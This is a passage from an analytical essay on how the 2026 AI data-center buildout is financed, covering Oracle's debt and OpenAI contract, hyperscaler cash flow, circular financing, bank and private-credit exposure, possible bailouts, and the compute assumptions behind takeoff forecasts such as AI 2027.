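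Investors reacted mainly to what the notice implied about Oracle's confidence in the site. Peck (2026) reported in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* that Oracle's shares fell about 4 percent and that the extra yield on other data-center bonds that depend on Oracle as a tenant jumped, then partly fell back. Oracle said the project was still on schedule.

Losing a funder doesn't always stop a data center project. In December 2025, Blue Owl dropped out of another Oracle campus for OpenAI, in Michigan. Talks over about $10 billion of financing had reportedly ended because of tighter lending, Oracle's debts and the risk of delays, according to w.media's *Oracle scrambles to calm nerves after stocks fall* (2025). But Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025) reported that the financing was largely going ahead as expected without Blue Owl's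 equity.

### Oracle's debts and its backlog

Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar in late September, and the cost of insuring its debt against default rose after the force majeure report. The bond price is less alarming than it looks, because the price of a bond with 29 years to run is very sensitive to interest rates. If such a bond pays 6 percent a year and investors start to demand 8 percent, its price falls to about 78 cents. CoreWeave's bond due in 2032 cost about the same in November but yielded far more, partly because it repays its face value 23 years sooner.

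At the end of November 2025, Oracle had net debt of $105 billion, including leases already on its books, and Morgan Stanley expected this to reach $290 billion by 2028. Oracle had also committed to $248 billion of data-center leases, two and a half times the total a quarter earlier. CRE Daily's *Data Centers Drive Oracle’s $248B AI Infrastructure Gamble* reports that these leases last 15 to 19 years, while S&P Global says Oracle's cloud customers sign for about five. If the rent is the same each year, about $165 billion to $183 billion of the $248 billion falls due after the first customers' contracts end.

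Oracle's defense is its backlog, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn, which was $664 billion at the end of August 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). On Oracle's September earnings call, finance chief Hilary Maxson said that about half would become revenue within 36 months. That is about $110 billion a year, compared with the roughly $90 billion that Oracle expects from its whole business in the year to May 2027. But OpenAI's contract could make up as much as 45 percent of the backlog, and Oracle will receive that money only if OpenAI can pay.

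Oracle also has to spend heavily before it can collect. It expects capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion this fiscal year, about as much as its revenue. In the quarter to August it spent $28.5 billion, and its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion. Free cash flow is normally cash from operations minus capital spending, so operations must have brought in about $23 billion, more than the quarter's revenue of $19.3 billion. Customer prepayments probably explain much of the gap. Oracle said its new AI contracts that quarter, worth more than $30 billion, needed no extra money from it because customers were paying in advance or bringing their own hardware. As at CoreWeave, prepayments leave less cash to collect later.

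### What OpenAI can pay

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In the third quarter, it had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its revenue covered about 48% of its costs.

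If the $300 billion Oracle contract runs for five years, like Oracle's other cloud deals, it will cost OpenAI an average of $60 billion a year, more than its current revenue. OpenAI has other suppliers too. *The AI bubble's shaky math*, a late-2025 article in Arab News by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, put its commitments for future computing at $1.4 trillion. That is 28 years of revenue at the current rate. OpenAI can meet commitments of this size only if it grows several times larger or keeps finding new investors. Otherwise it will have to ask its suppliers for easier terms. Frey noted that the rating agency Moody's had already warned about how much of Oracle's data-center growth depended on OpenAI.

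Anthropic is the best evidence that AI developers can cover their costs. Mills reports that its free cash flow turned positive in the third quarter of 2026. The company still had an operating loss that quarter, but cash flow can be positive despite a loss because customers can pay early and some expenses, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash. The quarter shows that users can pay enough to cover a leading developer's current bills, although OpenAI's users did not. It doesn't prove that Anthropic can afford its own much larger commitments for later years.

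### When a supplier invests in its customer

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, either directly or through another company. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in OpenAI and sells chips to Oracle, which rents computing to OpenAI.

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer. The developer spends all of it on computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company spends $6 billion of that on chips that cost $2 billion to make. The three companies' accounts would change as follows:

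| | Chip maker | Cloud company | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion | $10 billion | None |
| Profit or loss | $4 billion profit | $10 billion profit, before running costs and depreciation | $10 billion loss |
| Change in cash | Down $6 billion | Up $4 billion, before running costs | None |
| New assets | $10 billion of shares | $6 billion of chips | None |

The two suppliers report $16 billion of sales between them, although no user has paid anything. The chip maker has made a good investment if the developer attracts enough customers, but if the developer fails, the shares are worthless and the chip maker's $4 billion profit becomes a $6 billion loss.

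This is less dangerous for customers than the loans Lucent made around 2000, because they have nothing to repay. But the sales can mislead other builders about demand in the same way. A good check is how much of a developer's costs its own revenue covers. OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter.

### If the tenant asks to pay less

Suppose an AI developer has four years left on a contract to pay a cloud company $10 billion a year. The cloud company needs $8 billion of that for its loans, building rent and electricity. Market rents for computing then fall by 40 percent, and the developer asks for a discount.

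If the developer left, the cloud company might need six months to find a new tenant, who would pay $6 billion a year. Over the four years it would collect 3.5 × 6 = $21 billion, or an average of $5.25 billion a year. It should accept any offer above that from a developer that really can't pay more. A developer with plenty of money is in a weaker position, because the cloud company can sue for the full $40 billion. Either way, a cloud company that gets only $6 billion a year is $2 billion short each year.

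If rents have instead risen by 20 percent, the cloud company could lose its tenant, leave the chips idle for six months and still collect $42 billion, more than under the original contract.

A guarantee from a larger company can cover the shortfall. Google has guaranteed rent that Fluidstack, a much smaller computing company, owes to the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf at its Lake Mariner site in New York State. With that support, TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion of bonds. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) puts borrowing costs at 7 to 9 percent for data centers with strong tenants and about 15 percent for those with weak or unknown ones. On $3.2 billion, the difference between 8 and 15 percent is $224 million a year in interest.

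The protection depends on the guarantee's terms, though. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) explains that a bond can get an investment-grade rating if a hyperscaler guarantees an unrated tenant's lease. But if the guarantee has a cap or starts only when rent is due, the rating depends on the project, and bondholders bear the risk that the builder never finishes. In the example above, reletting would bring the cloud company $19 billion less than the original contract, so a guarantee capped at $10 billion would cover about half of its loss.

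If the AI developer defaults and nobody has guaranteed its payments, the cloud company becomes one of many creditors in a bankruptcy. It keeps its chips, but also its debts and long building leases. In New Mexico, Oracle would be in this position if OpenAI failed, and the banks would be at risk only if Oracle then failed too. The banks could take over the buildings and look for a tenant with its own chips. Compute North's lenders recovered their money from sites with power connections, but a campus still waiting for a gas pipeline would be much harder to sell.

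### Finding another tenant

For now, Oracle has little trouble finding tenants. Co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that when GPU contracts expired in the quarter to August, Oracle renewed or resold all of them at 20 percent higher prices. Most of those chips were at least four years old. Customers were using 97.9 percent of Oracle's GPUs. The company delivered another 850 megawatts of AI computing that quarter, nearly three times as much as in the quarter before. Oracle has an interest in presenting good numbers, but these fit the rise in market rents during 2026.

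They are weaker evidence about a site as large as Project Jupiter. Anthropic was short of compute in the third quarter and might have gladly taken over some of OpenAI's capacity. But by late November it was giving up the roughly 50,000 H200s it rented from SpaceX. Those chips amount to about 1 percent of the computing power Epoch AI projects for New Mexico. Very few companies could use the whole campus, and they would be bargaining in 2028, when chips may be much easier to get.

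OpenAI could also reduce the amount of computing it wants before the campus opens. Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings, so the banks might get all their money back. But Oracle would have little reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on chips without a customer for them. Much of the planned computing might never exist, even if the lenders lost nothing. In the bitcoin bust, by contrast, lenders lost money but the computing capacity survived.

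## Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft: builders with cash of their own

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft own about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and they could pay for much more without selling bonds. Epoch AI estimates that these four and Oracle together held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Oracle had the equivalent of just over a million H100s, less than a tenth of the five companies' compute, so the other four had about 65 percent of the world total. For their combined share to rise to 71 percent, the five must have bought more than 71 percent of the compute added in those two years.

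These shares are rough because Epoch AI infers who bought Nvidia's chips from analysts' estimates and the companies' spending. It also puts a significant minority of the world's compute in a group called "Other", and its data end before the neoclouds' heavy borrowing in 2026.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so if either went bankrupt, most of the machines it uses would stay with cloud companies.

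The four hyperscalers also depend on other companies' money more than the ownership figures suggest. They rent some chips from neoclouds, and outside investors pay for many of their buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes how Meta is putting up 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then lease. Others must provide the remaining $33 billion or so. If credit dried up, Meta could still buy chips but might have to pay for more of the buildings itself.

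### Could they build without borrowing?

The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Not all of the 2026 money is for AI. Amazon's $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, also pays for robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026).

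Free cash flow was negative at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. The table's figures for free cash flow and for Microsoft's spending come from Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), and those for the other companies' spending come from Fitzgerald. The last column shows how much spending each company would have had to cut to avoid using savings or raising money that quarter.

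| Company | Planned 2026 capital spending | Third-quarter capital spending | Third-quarter free cash flow | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | 18% |
| Amazon | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | 43% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | 6% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | None |
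| All four | $720–740 billion | $210.2 billion | −$26.1 billion | 21% |

The total cut is 21 percent because Microsoft's surplus can't cover Amazon's shortfall. So if the bond market had closed, the four could still have done about four-fifths of their record building that quarter. The 21 percent figure probably overstates the cut they would have needed. Over the 12 months to September, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, which implies that cutting capital spending by about 20 percent would have brought its free cash flow to zero for the year. Alphabet's quarter included a $5.2 billion European fine and the cost of building up stocks of the AI chips it sells.

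They can also sell shares. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from stock and $28.7 billion from notes, Rijo reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Together, these are more than four times its third-quarter shortfall. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to fund investment.

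But the four companies' combined free cash flow over 12 months was $62 billion in September 2026, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Yicai reports that S&P expects the four, together with Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

Goldman Sachs has estimated that debt will fund over a third of AI investment in 2027. That looks high for the four hyperscalers alone. Their operations brought in about $184 billion in cash in the third quarter, an annual rate of $736 billion. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027, that cash flow will fall short by 26 percent if it doesn't grow, or by 12 percent if it grows by 20 percent. For the whole industry, a third is plausible, because neoclouds and data-center landlords borrow a much larger share of what they spend.

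### Three trillion dollars of promises

Future commitments make it harder to cut spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). That consists of $1.3 trillion in leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Some of the leases run for 30 years, so the total is a poor guide to how much falls due in any one year. It also includes spending unrelated to data centers, such as Meta's consumer hardware and content for Alphabet and Amazon.

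Alphabet has the largest commitments, at about $1.08 trillion, or more than six years of its operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate. Part of that total is for electricity and video rights, and some falls due after 2031. Alphabet's quarterly report also lists $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet guarantees Fluidstack's rent, for example. In an AI bust, many such tenants could fail together, and Alphabet would have to pay just when its own cloud customers were cutting back.

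Microsoft has $677 billion of future revenue under contract from commercial customers, and Alphabet has a backlog of $567.7 billion. But $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog comes from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns.

### Does the spending earn enough?

Gartner (2026) calculated that owners of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. It expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, a gap of at least $4.9 trillion. That revenue is only about half of the planned spending of $7 trillion, so they would fall short even without the 12 percent target. The cutoff at 2030 matters more than the target, because it leaves out most of the revenue from the newest chips. Gartner thinks the return could reach 12 percent, but not before the end of 2032.

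The result also depends heavily on what counts as AI revenue. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that Gartner credits data centers with at most 30 percent of consumer and business spending on AI software, services and consumer products. If 30 percent is $3.6 trillion, total AI revenue over the period must be about $12 trillion, so Hong's total of $4.4 trillion "by 2030" must be a yearly figure. Data-center owners would need 71 percent of the $12 trillion to reach $8.5 trillion.

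Suppose a customer pays $100 to a software company, which pays $50 of it to Anthropic. If Anthropic spends 58 cents of each dollar it receives on compute, the cloud company gets up to $29, close to Gartner's 30 percent. If the customer buys directly from Anthropic, the cloud company gets up to $58. If Google sells the customer a subscription to its own model, running on its own chips, it receives the full $100, although it has to spend some of that on research, staff and sales.

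Some returns on AI spending appear as revenue from other products. Meta uses AI mainly to improve its advertising, and its advertising revenue was $13 billion higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. If AI caused half of that increase, it was adding revenue at a rate of $26 billion a year.

Cloud revenue has also been growing fast. Quarterly revenue rose 39 percent from a year earlier to $46.0 billion at Amazon, 48 percent to $33.2 billion at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent to $30.7 billion at Google. The combined increase was about $39 billion for the quarter, or $157 billion at an annual rate. That includes ordinary cloud services and Google's chip sales, and some of it comes from AI developers spending investors' money. Even so, the hyperscalers are finding buyers for much of what they build.

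In November, Gartner forecast that the world would spend $2.4 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, 53 percent more than in 2026. That implies nearly $1.6 trillion for 2026, while its October analysis put AI providers' spending at just under $1 trillion. The November forecast must cover a broader category, so comparing it with the $3.6 trillion of revenue would be a mistake.

Gartner estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of spending will be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030. Its numbers support a forecast of large write-downs, but they are weaker evidence that hyperscalers will run out of money, because a write-down doesn't reduce a company's cash.

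### A bust in which the stock still grows

Suppose neoclouds stop building and the four hyperscalers cut their spending by 25 percent. That is slightly more than the 21 percent cut they would have needed to keep spending within their third-quarter cash flow.

Nobody knows exactly how much of the new compute neoclouds buy, so it is safer to assume that everyone except the four stops building, including Oracle and Chinese companies. If the four normally buy two-thirds of new compute, yearly additions fall to

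2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2

of their former level.

Total compute still grows as long as owners add more than they retire. Let the stock at the end of 2026 be 100 units. If compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, close to the rate Epoch AI found, companies bought 60 of those units in 2026, 24 in 2025, 10 in 2024, 4 in 2023 and 2 earlier. If owners retire chips after five years, they retire few at first. In the stress case, companies add 30 units a year instead of 60. The last column assumes each dollar also buys 30 percent more compute every year.

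| End of year | Units retired that year | Stock if additions stay at 60 | Stock in the stress case | Stress case with cheaper compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | 2 | 158 | 128 | 137 |
| 2028 | 4 | 214 | 154 | 184 |
| 2029 | 10 | 264 | 174 | 240 |
| 2030 | 24 | 300 | 180 | 301 |
| 2031 | 60 | 300 | 150 | 353 |

In the stress case, the stock of AI computing grows by 28 percent in 2027 even though companies have halved their purchases. It keeps growing until 2031, when the many chips bought in 2026 wear out at the same time. If compute gets cheaper, the stock grows throughout the period.

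That is still a severe slowdown. If compute had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would have reached 250 units at the end of 2027, about twice as much as in the stress case. Even steady spending would not have sustained that pace, because companies would have had to add 150 units in 2027 after adding 60 in 2026. Growth would therefore slow sharply if purchases merely stopped rising, well before any company went bankrupt.

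The hyperscalers' cuts could reduce chip purchases more than the example assumes. About 65 percent of Alphabet's technical spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, and 35 percent to data centers. If all four companies had that mix and kept paying for buildings they had already started, they would have to cut equipment spending by 38 percent to cut total spending by 25 percent. Companies would then add about 25 units in 2027 instead of 30. But chip makers that had lost half their orders would probably lower their prices.

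### Would the four cut back?

Shareholders may push these companies to spend less on data centers. Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6 percent the day after its third-quarter results, their largest one-day fall, although Google Cloud's revenue had doubled. Amazon's fell by about 7 percent in late trading. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's shares also dropped after results that looked strong at first glance. Phillips thinks investors are growing wary of data-center spending. But investors had other reasons to sell. Alphabet's advertising revenue was lower than they expected, Amazon gave a cautious holiday forecast and Meta took a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement.

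So far, the companies have not given in. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but only because other companies delivered computing capacity late. Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Shareholders have particularly little power over Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.

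Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." He expects the company's cloud revenue to grow by about 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and says customers take new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it. While demand is that strong, a company that cuts back alone loses customers to its rivals. Established British railways built some of their lines in the 1840s for a similar reason.

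Fear of falling behind would probably keep the four companies building through a credit squeeze that mainly hurts neoclouds. That motive would be weaker if demand for AI fell, because a hyperscaler with idle chips can't win customers by buying more, and its rivals would have the same reason to stop. Lower demand would also reduce the companies' cash flow, leaving them less money to spend. They could then plausibly cut spending by more than a quarter.

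A bust would also let hyperscalers buy distressed sites cheaply, as Level 3 did with weaker fiber carriers. These purchases would mostly preserve existing compute rather than add to it. If a hyperscaler pays $5 billion for a neocloud's running cluster instead of spending $10 billion on a new one, it keeps the old chips running but doesn't order new ones. Buying an unfinished site with a power connection can add compute, because the buyer can install chips there that it would otherwise have had no place to put.

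## Could losses spread to banks and the wider economy?

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-center developers, AI special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites this estimate from the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability. A fall in GPU rents could ruin several neoclouds and their lenders without much harm to anyone else. It would set off Fisher's full spiral only if the losses stopped banks from lending to ordinary companies and home buyers, or made people outside the industry spend much less.

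Most of the banks' $1 trillion is probably safe, since utilities and companies like Microsoft would survive an AI bust. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of it and banks recovered 60 cents on the dollar, the loss would be $40 billion. If they defaulted on 30 percent and banks recovered 40 cents, it would be $180 billion. American banks earned about $268 billion in 2024, so the larger loss would equal about eight months of their profit, though some banks would lose far more than others. Yicai reports that the Fed found bank capital near record highs. But banks also have large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets, which grow when long-term interest rates rise.

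### Private credit, insurers and pensions

When a private credit fund makes a bad loan, its investors lose money before the bank that lends to the fund does. Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found that about 20 percent of these funds lend to AI-related companies, and that such loans make up about 5 percent of the average fund's lending. If that average includes the funds with no AI loans, then AI loans average about a quarter of lending at the funds that make them.

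Suppose a fund has lent $100 million, with $60 million from investors and $40 million from a bank. Its AI borrowers then repay only 20 cents on the dollar, about what telecom bondholders recovered after 2001. If 5 percent of the money went to AI companies, the fund loses $4 million, or 7 percent of the investors' money. If 25 percent went to them, it loses $20 million, or a third of the investors' money. The bank can get its $40 million back in either case. The investors are often pension funds and insurers, which can spread a loss over many years, so few savers would have to cut their spending at once.

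Most private credit funds lock up investors' money for four to eight years, which prevents a run. Business development companies, which also lend mainly to smaller firms, are more exposed to one. By November their prices had fallen, investors were withdrawing more money than they were putting in, and funds were still limiting withdrawals. The limits prevent forced sales, but a fund with net withdrawals can't make many new loans.

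*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a summary of the International Monetary Fund's latest stability report, describes a faster way for losses to spread. Private credit funds have promised many companies credit on demand. If money became tight, these companies could borrow what they were promised just as the funds ran short of cash, leaving less for other borrowers. A maker of dental equipment could then lose its credit because of losses on a data center in Texas. Bernanke thought this kind of damage to lending helped make the Depression so deep.

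Vamvakidis and Wu also warn that pension funds and insurers have bought more derivatives and more assets that are hard to sell. An investor that loses money on derivatives may have to hand over cash within days. It can't sell a private loan that fast, so it sells government bonds or shares. British pension funds ran short of cash this way in September 2022, even though their borrowers had not defaulted. They sold government bonds, and prices fell so quickly that the Bank of England had to step in as a buyer.

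### Share prices and lost orders

A fall in share prices could hurt the economy more than defaults would. Suppose American households lose $10 trillion in the stock market and cut their annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, which is within the usual range of estimates. Their spending would fall by $300 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP, even if no one defaulted. Households are fairly well placed to absorb this. According to Yicai, the Fed found that household debt relative to GDP was below its historical median and that most homeowners had substantial equity in their homes.

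The economy would also lose orders for buildings and equipment. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that chip factories and data centers added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth in the three years after 2022. That boost would disappear if spending merely stopped rising. In mid-2025 this spending was about 1 percent of GDP, so halving it within a year would reduce growth by about half a percentage point, or less if many of the canceled chips were imports. Together with the fall in household spending, this would reduce growth by about 1.5 points, slowing an economy growing at 2 percent to about 0.5 percent. That slowdown would be far milder than the depression of 1929–33, when output fell by almost a third.

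Past investment booms suggest a slowdown of similar size. Across several countries, growth a year after a boom was on average more than 1 percentage point lower than during the boom. The largest drop in the comparison followed the American dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP. The stock market crashed at the same time, so lost investment doesn't explain the whole drop.

Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks "moderate" in January 2026, partly because AI investment was only half as large, relative to GDP, as the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. That comparison is already out of date, because the four hyperscalers plan to spend over 70 percent more in 2026 than in 2025. The Fed thought in November that the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the telecom boom.

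### What the official reports measured

Official estimates of the money at stake range from $200 billion to $4 trillion, mainly because they count different things. The largest comes from the Bank of England, whose *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains what the $4 trillion covers.

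| Source | Estimate | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues, BIS, January 2026 | Over $200 billion of private credit to AI-related companies, rising to perhaps $300–600 billion by 2030 | Debt hidden in separate companies. The total also includes some ordinary cloud and data companies |
| Vamvakidis and Wu, IMF, October 2026 | $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in 14 circular deals, in return for $1.4 trillion of future revenue | How much of that revenue will arrive |
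| Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg, November 2026 | Over $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing, and over $3 trillion of other commitments at seven companies | The full amount of private credit, and commitments by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Bank of England, in EconoTimes, November 2026 | Slightly more than $4 trillion of debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities at hyperscalers | How much the companies would really lose |

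The Fed's $3 trillion is a maximum, and much of it falls due only over many years. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from company filings and found that most of it is the seven companies' own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies make up about 4 percent, or $120 billion. That estimate may already be too low, because Nvidia's largest guarantee, for a campus in Ohio, could reach $105 billion, and Alphabet's guarantees and backstops are nearly as large.

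Most of the seven companies are also financially strong, but OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend far more relative to their revenue. Part of the seven's expected earnings depends on money that these two have yet to raise or receive from customers. The European Central Bank raises the same concern in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), warning that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

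The Fed found that advanced computing accounted for about 31 percent of investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. The Bank of England's figure is about 8 percent, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), but it covers only hyperscalers and compares them with investment-grade companies worldwide. By either measure, an ordinary bond fund now lends to AI builders even if its manager didn't set out to invest in AI.

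An IMF stress test found that banks with 22 percent of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The test assumed a general economic shock, so it does not predict the damage from an AI bust, but it suggests that many banks would have little room to lend if one came during a wider recession.

The Bank of England found that markets had swung repeatedly as investors changed their minds about AI earnings, but that trouble had so far spread little between them. Still, 87 percent of the people in finance who answered the Fed's autumn survey named AI as a major risk, up from 50 percent in May, although only 23 people took part.

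### Is this another 2007?

American households owed more than $10 trillion on their homes in 2007, over 70 percent of GDP. The Fed's estimate of public debt for advanced computing is $1.1 trillion, less than 4 percent of GDP today. Shareholders also stand to lose a great deal before lenders do, because the largest AI builders have historically had less debt than other companies.

The comparison is less comforting if it includes only subprime mortgages, the loans to risky borrowers that started the trouble. These came to about $1.3 trillion in 2007, not much more than AI debt now. Their losses caused a crisis because banks and funds had bought mortgage securities using loans due within days or weeks, and nobody knew who would fail next. Fed governor Michael Barr sees a similar danger in AI finance, where a sell-off can worsen because "it is hard to know where risk resides."

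The danger therefore depends more on how the holders of AI debt finance themselves than on the total amount of debt. Banks look much safer than in 2007, since they have more capital and few depend heavily on funding that could disappear suddenly. Hedge funds and life insurers look weaker. Yicai reports that hedge-fund leverage is the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013. The largest life insurers' leverage is also high by historical standards, and life insurers hold some of the riskier slices of data-center debt.

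Wray's Minskyan forecast of an AI crash is more alarming, but it depends on prices falling toward zero. Prices in general were rising in late 2026, partly because energy was expensive. Inflation makes fixed-rate debts easier to repay, whereas falling prices made farmers' debts harder to repay in 1932. But inflation doesn't help a neocloud if the rents it charges are falling, particularly if its loan has a floating interest rate.

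### Minsky's two brakes

Minsky thought modern economies had two protections against another Depression. One is a large government whose deficit grows in a slump. In his simplest model that includes a government, total profits equal investment plus the government's deficit. Suppose AI companies cut investment by $200 billion, and the deficit grows by $80 billion because tax receipts fall and unemployment benefits rise. Profits across the economy then fall by $120 billion instead of $200 billion, so more companies can keep paying their debts.

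The other protection is a central bank acting as lender of last resort. It lends to sound banks that have run short of cash, so they don't have to sell assets at any price or call in good loans. This breaks Fisher's chain near the start, where forced selling begins. Minsky also warned that lenders who come through one crisis unharmed will take bigger risks in the next boom.

Governments have less room to run large deficits in a slump than they used to. Vamvakidis and Wu blame high public debt, inflation and borrowing costs, and the Bank of England found government bond yields near two-decade highs in several countries. For a government whose debt equals its GDP, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs 1 percent of GDP a year. Much of the increase in the deficit would still happen automatically, because tax revenue falls in a slump, but a large new stimulus would be harder.

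Inflation also makes it harder for central banks to cut interest rates. CFi.CN reports that the Bank of England has already raised rates, and that market prices imply an 80 percent chance of another rise in December. Higher rates lower the value of lenders' fixed-rate assets, which can reduce the supply of credit, as the Fed warned in *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*.

But a central bank can raise interest rates and still lend in an emergency. The Bank of England was raising rates in 2022 when it bought bonds to stop the pension funds' forced selling. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed began lending to banks against the full face value of their bonds and raised rates again ten days later. Regulators can also let banks use capital they have set aside for bad times. The Bank of England kept such a buffer at 2 percent this autumn, according to Financial News' *What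 did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). It could lower the buffer in a slump.

An AI bust might make it easier for central banks to cut interest rates. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be helping to push up global real interest rates, because AI builders compete with other borrowers for capital. If the builders stopped borrowing, some of that pressure would ease. But central banks would have a harder choice if expensive oil kept inflation high while AI companies were cutting jobs and orders.

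### Rescuing the builders

Neither brake would save a neocloud whose chips will never earn back their cost. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, told CNBC that AI developers' liabilities are so large that they will have to ask the government to "nationalise us, please". Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, extends the argument to data center debt and predicts that Washington will end up with the risk. Many investors assumed the government would support Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, and the government took control of it in 2008. Feeley's piece does not report any official plan to take on data center debt.

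OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal guarantee for chip financing in November 2025 but soon said the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, but his statement is weak evidence of what a government would do in a real crisis. In August 2025 the US government had already taken a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel, partly on national-security grounds, paying with $8.9 billion of grants it had previously awarded. The government actually carried out that policy, though Intel makes chips and does not build data centers for AI developers. Vamvakidis and Wu propose acting before a crisis, by making banks hold more capital against loans to AI companies and limiting how much banks can lend to them.

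Some kinds of rescue would add compute, while others would only protect investors:

- A public guarantee on existing loans would save lenders but add no chips. A guarantee on new loans could keep building going. It looks free at first, but if the government guarantees $10 billion of loans with a 30 percent chance of default and would lose 60 cents on the dollar, the expected cost is $1.8 billion.
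- If a government rented idle GPUs, it would support rents and help their owners pay their debts. It would add compute only if it ordered capacity that nobody else would build. Replacing a 25 percent cut by the four hyperscalers would take about $180 billion a year.
- A state takeover of a bankrupt neocloud would keep its machines running, but a private buyer would probably do that anyway as long as rents covered running costs.

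The national-security case for a rescue is that the country needs enough computing, which doesn't require saving the investors who financed it. A government that feared falling behind China could let shareholders and bondholders take their losses, then pay to finish the half-built sites.

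## What takeoff scenarios assume about investment

A takeoff scenario is a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development, or the whole economy, until progress becomes very fast. These forecasts depend on compute continuing to grow for at least a year or two, and sometimes much longer. The most detailed one carefully estimates how many chips factories can make, but gives little detail on who will lend the money to buy them.

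### Chips run short before money does

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that stays ahead of its rivals by using AI to do AI research. In March 2027 it has an AI that programs better and faster than its best engineers, and by the end of that year AIs surpass humans at every task. Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, worked out the compute behind it in *Compute Forecast* (2025), which projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

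That growth rate is based on the supply of chips. Dean expects chips to get 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to make 1.65 times as many, for combined growth of about 2.2 times a year (1.35 × 1.65). The main limits on production are fast memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor. The calculation does not include any limit on funding.

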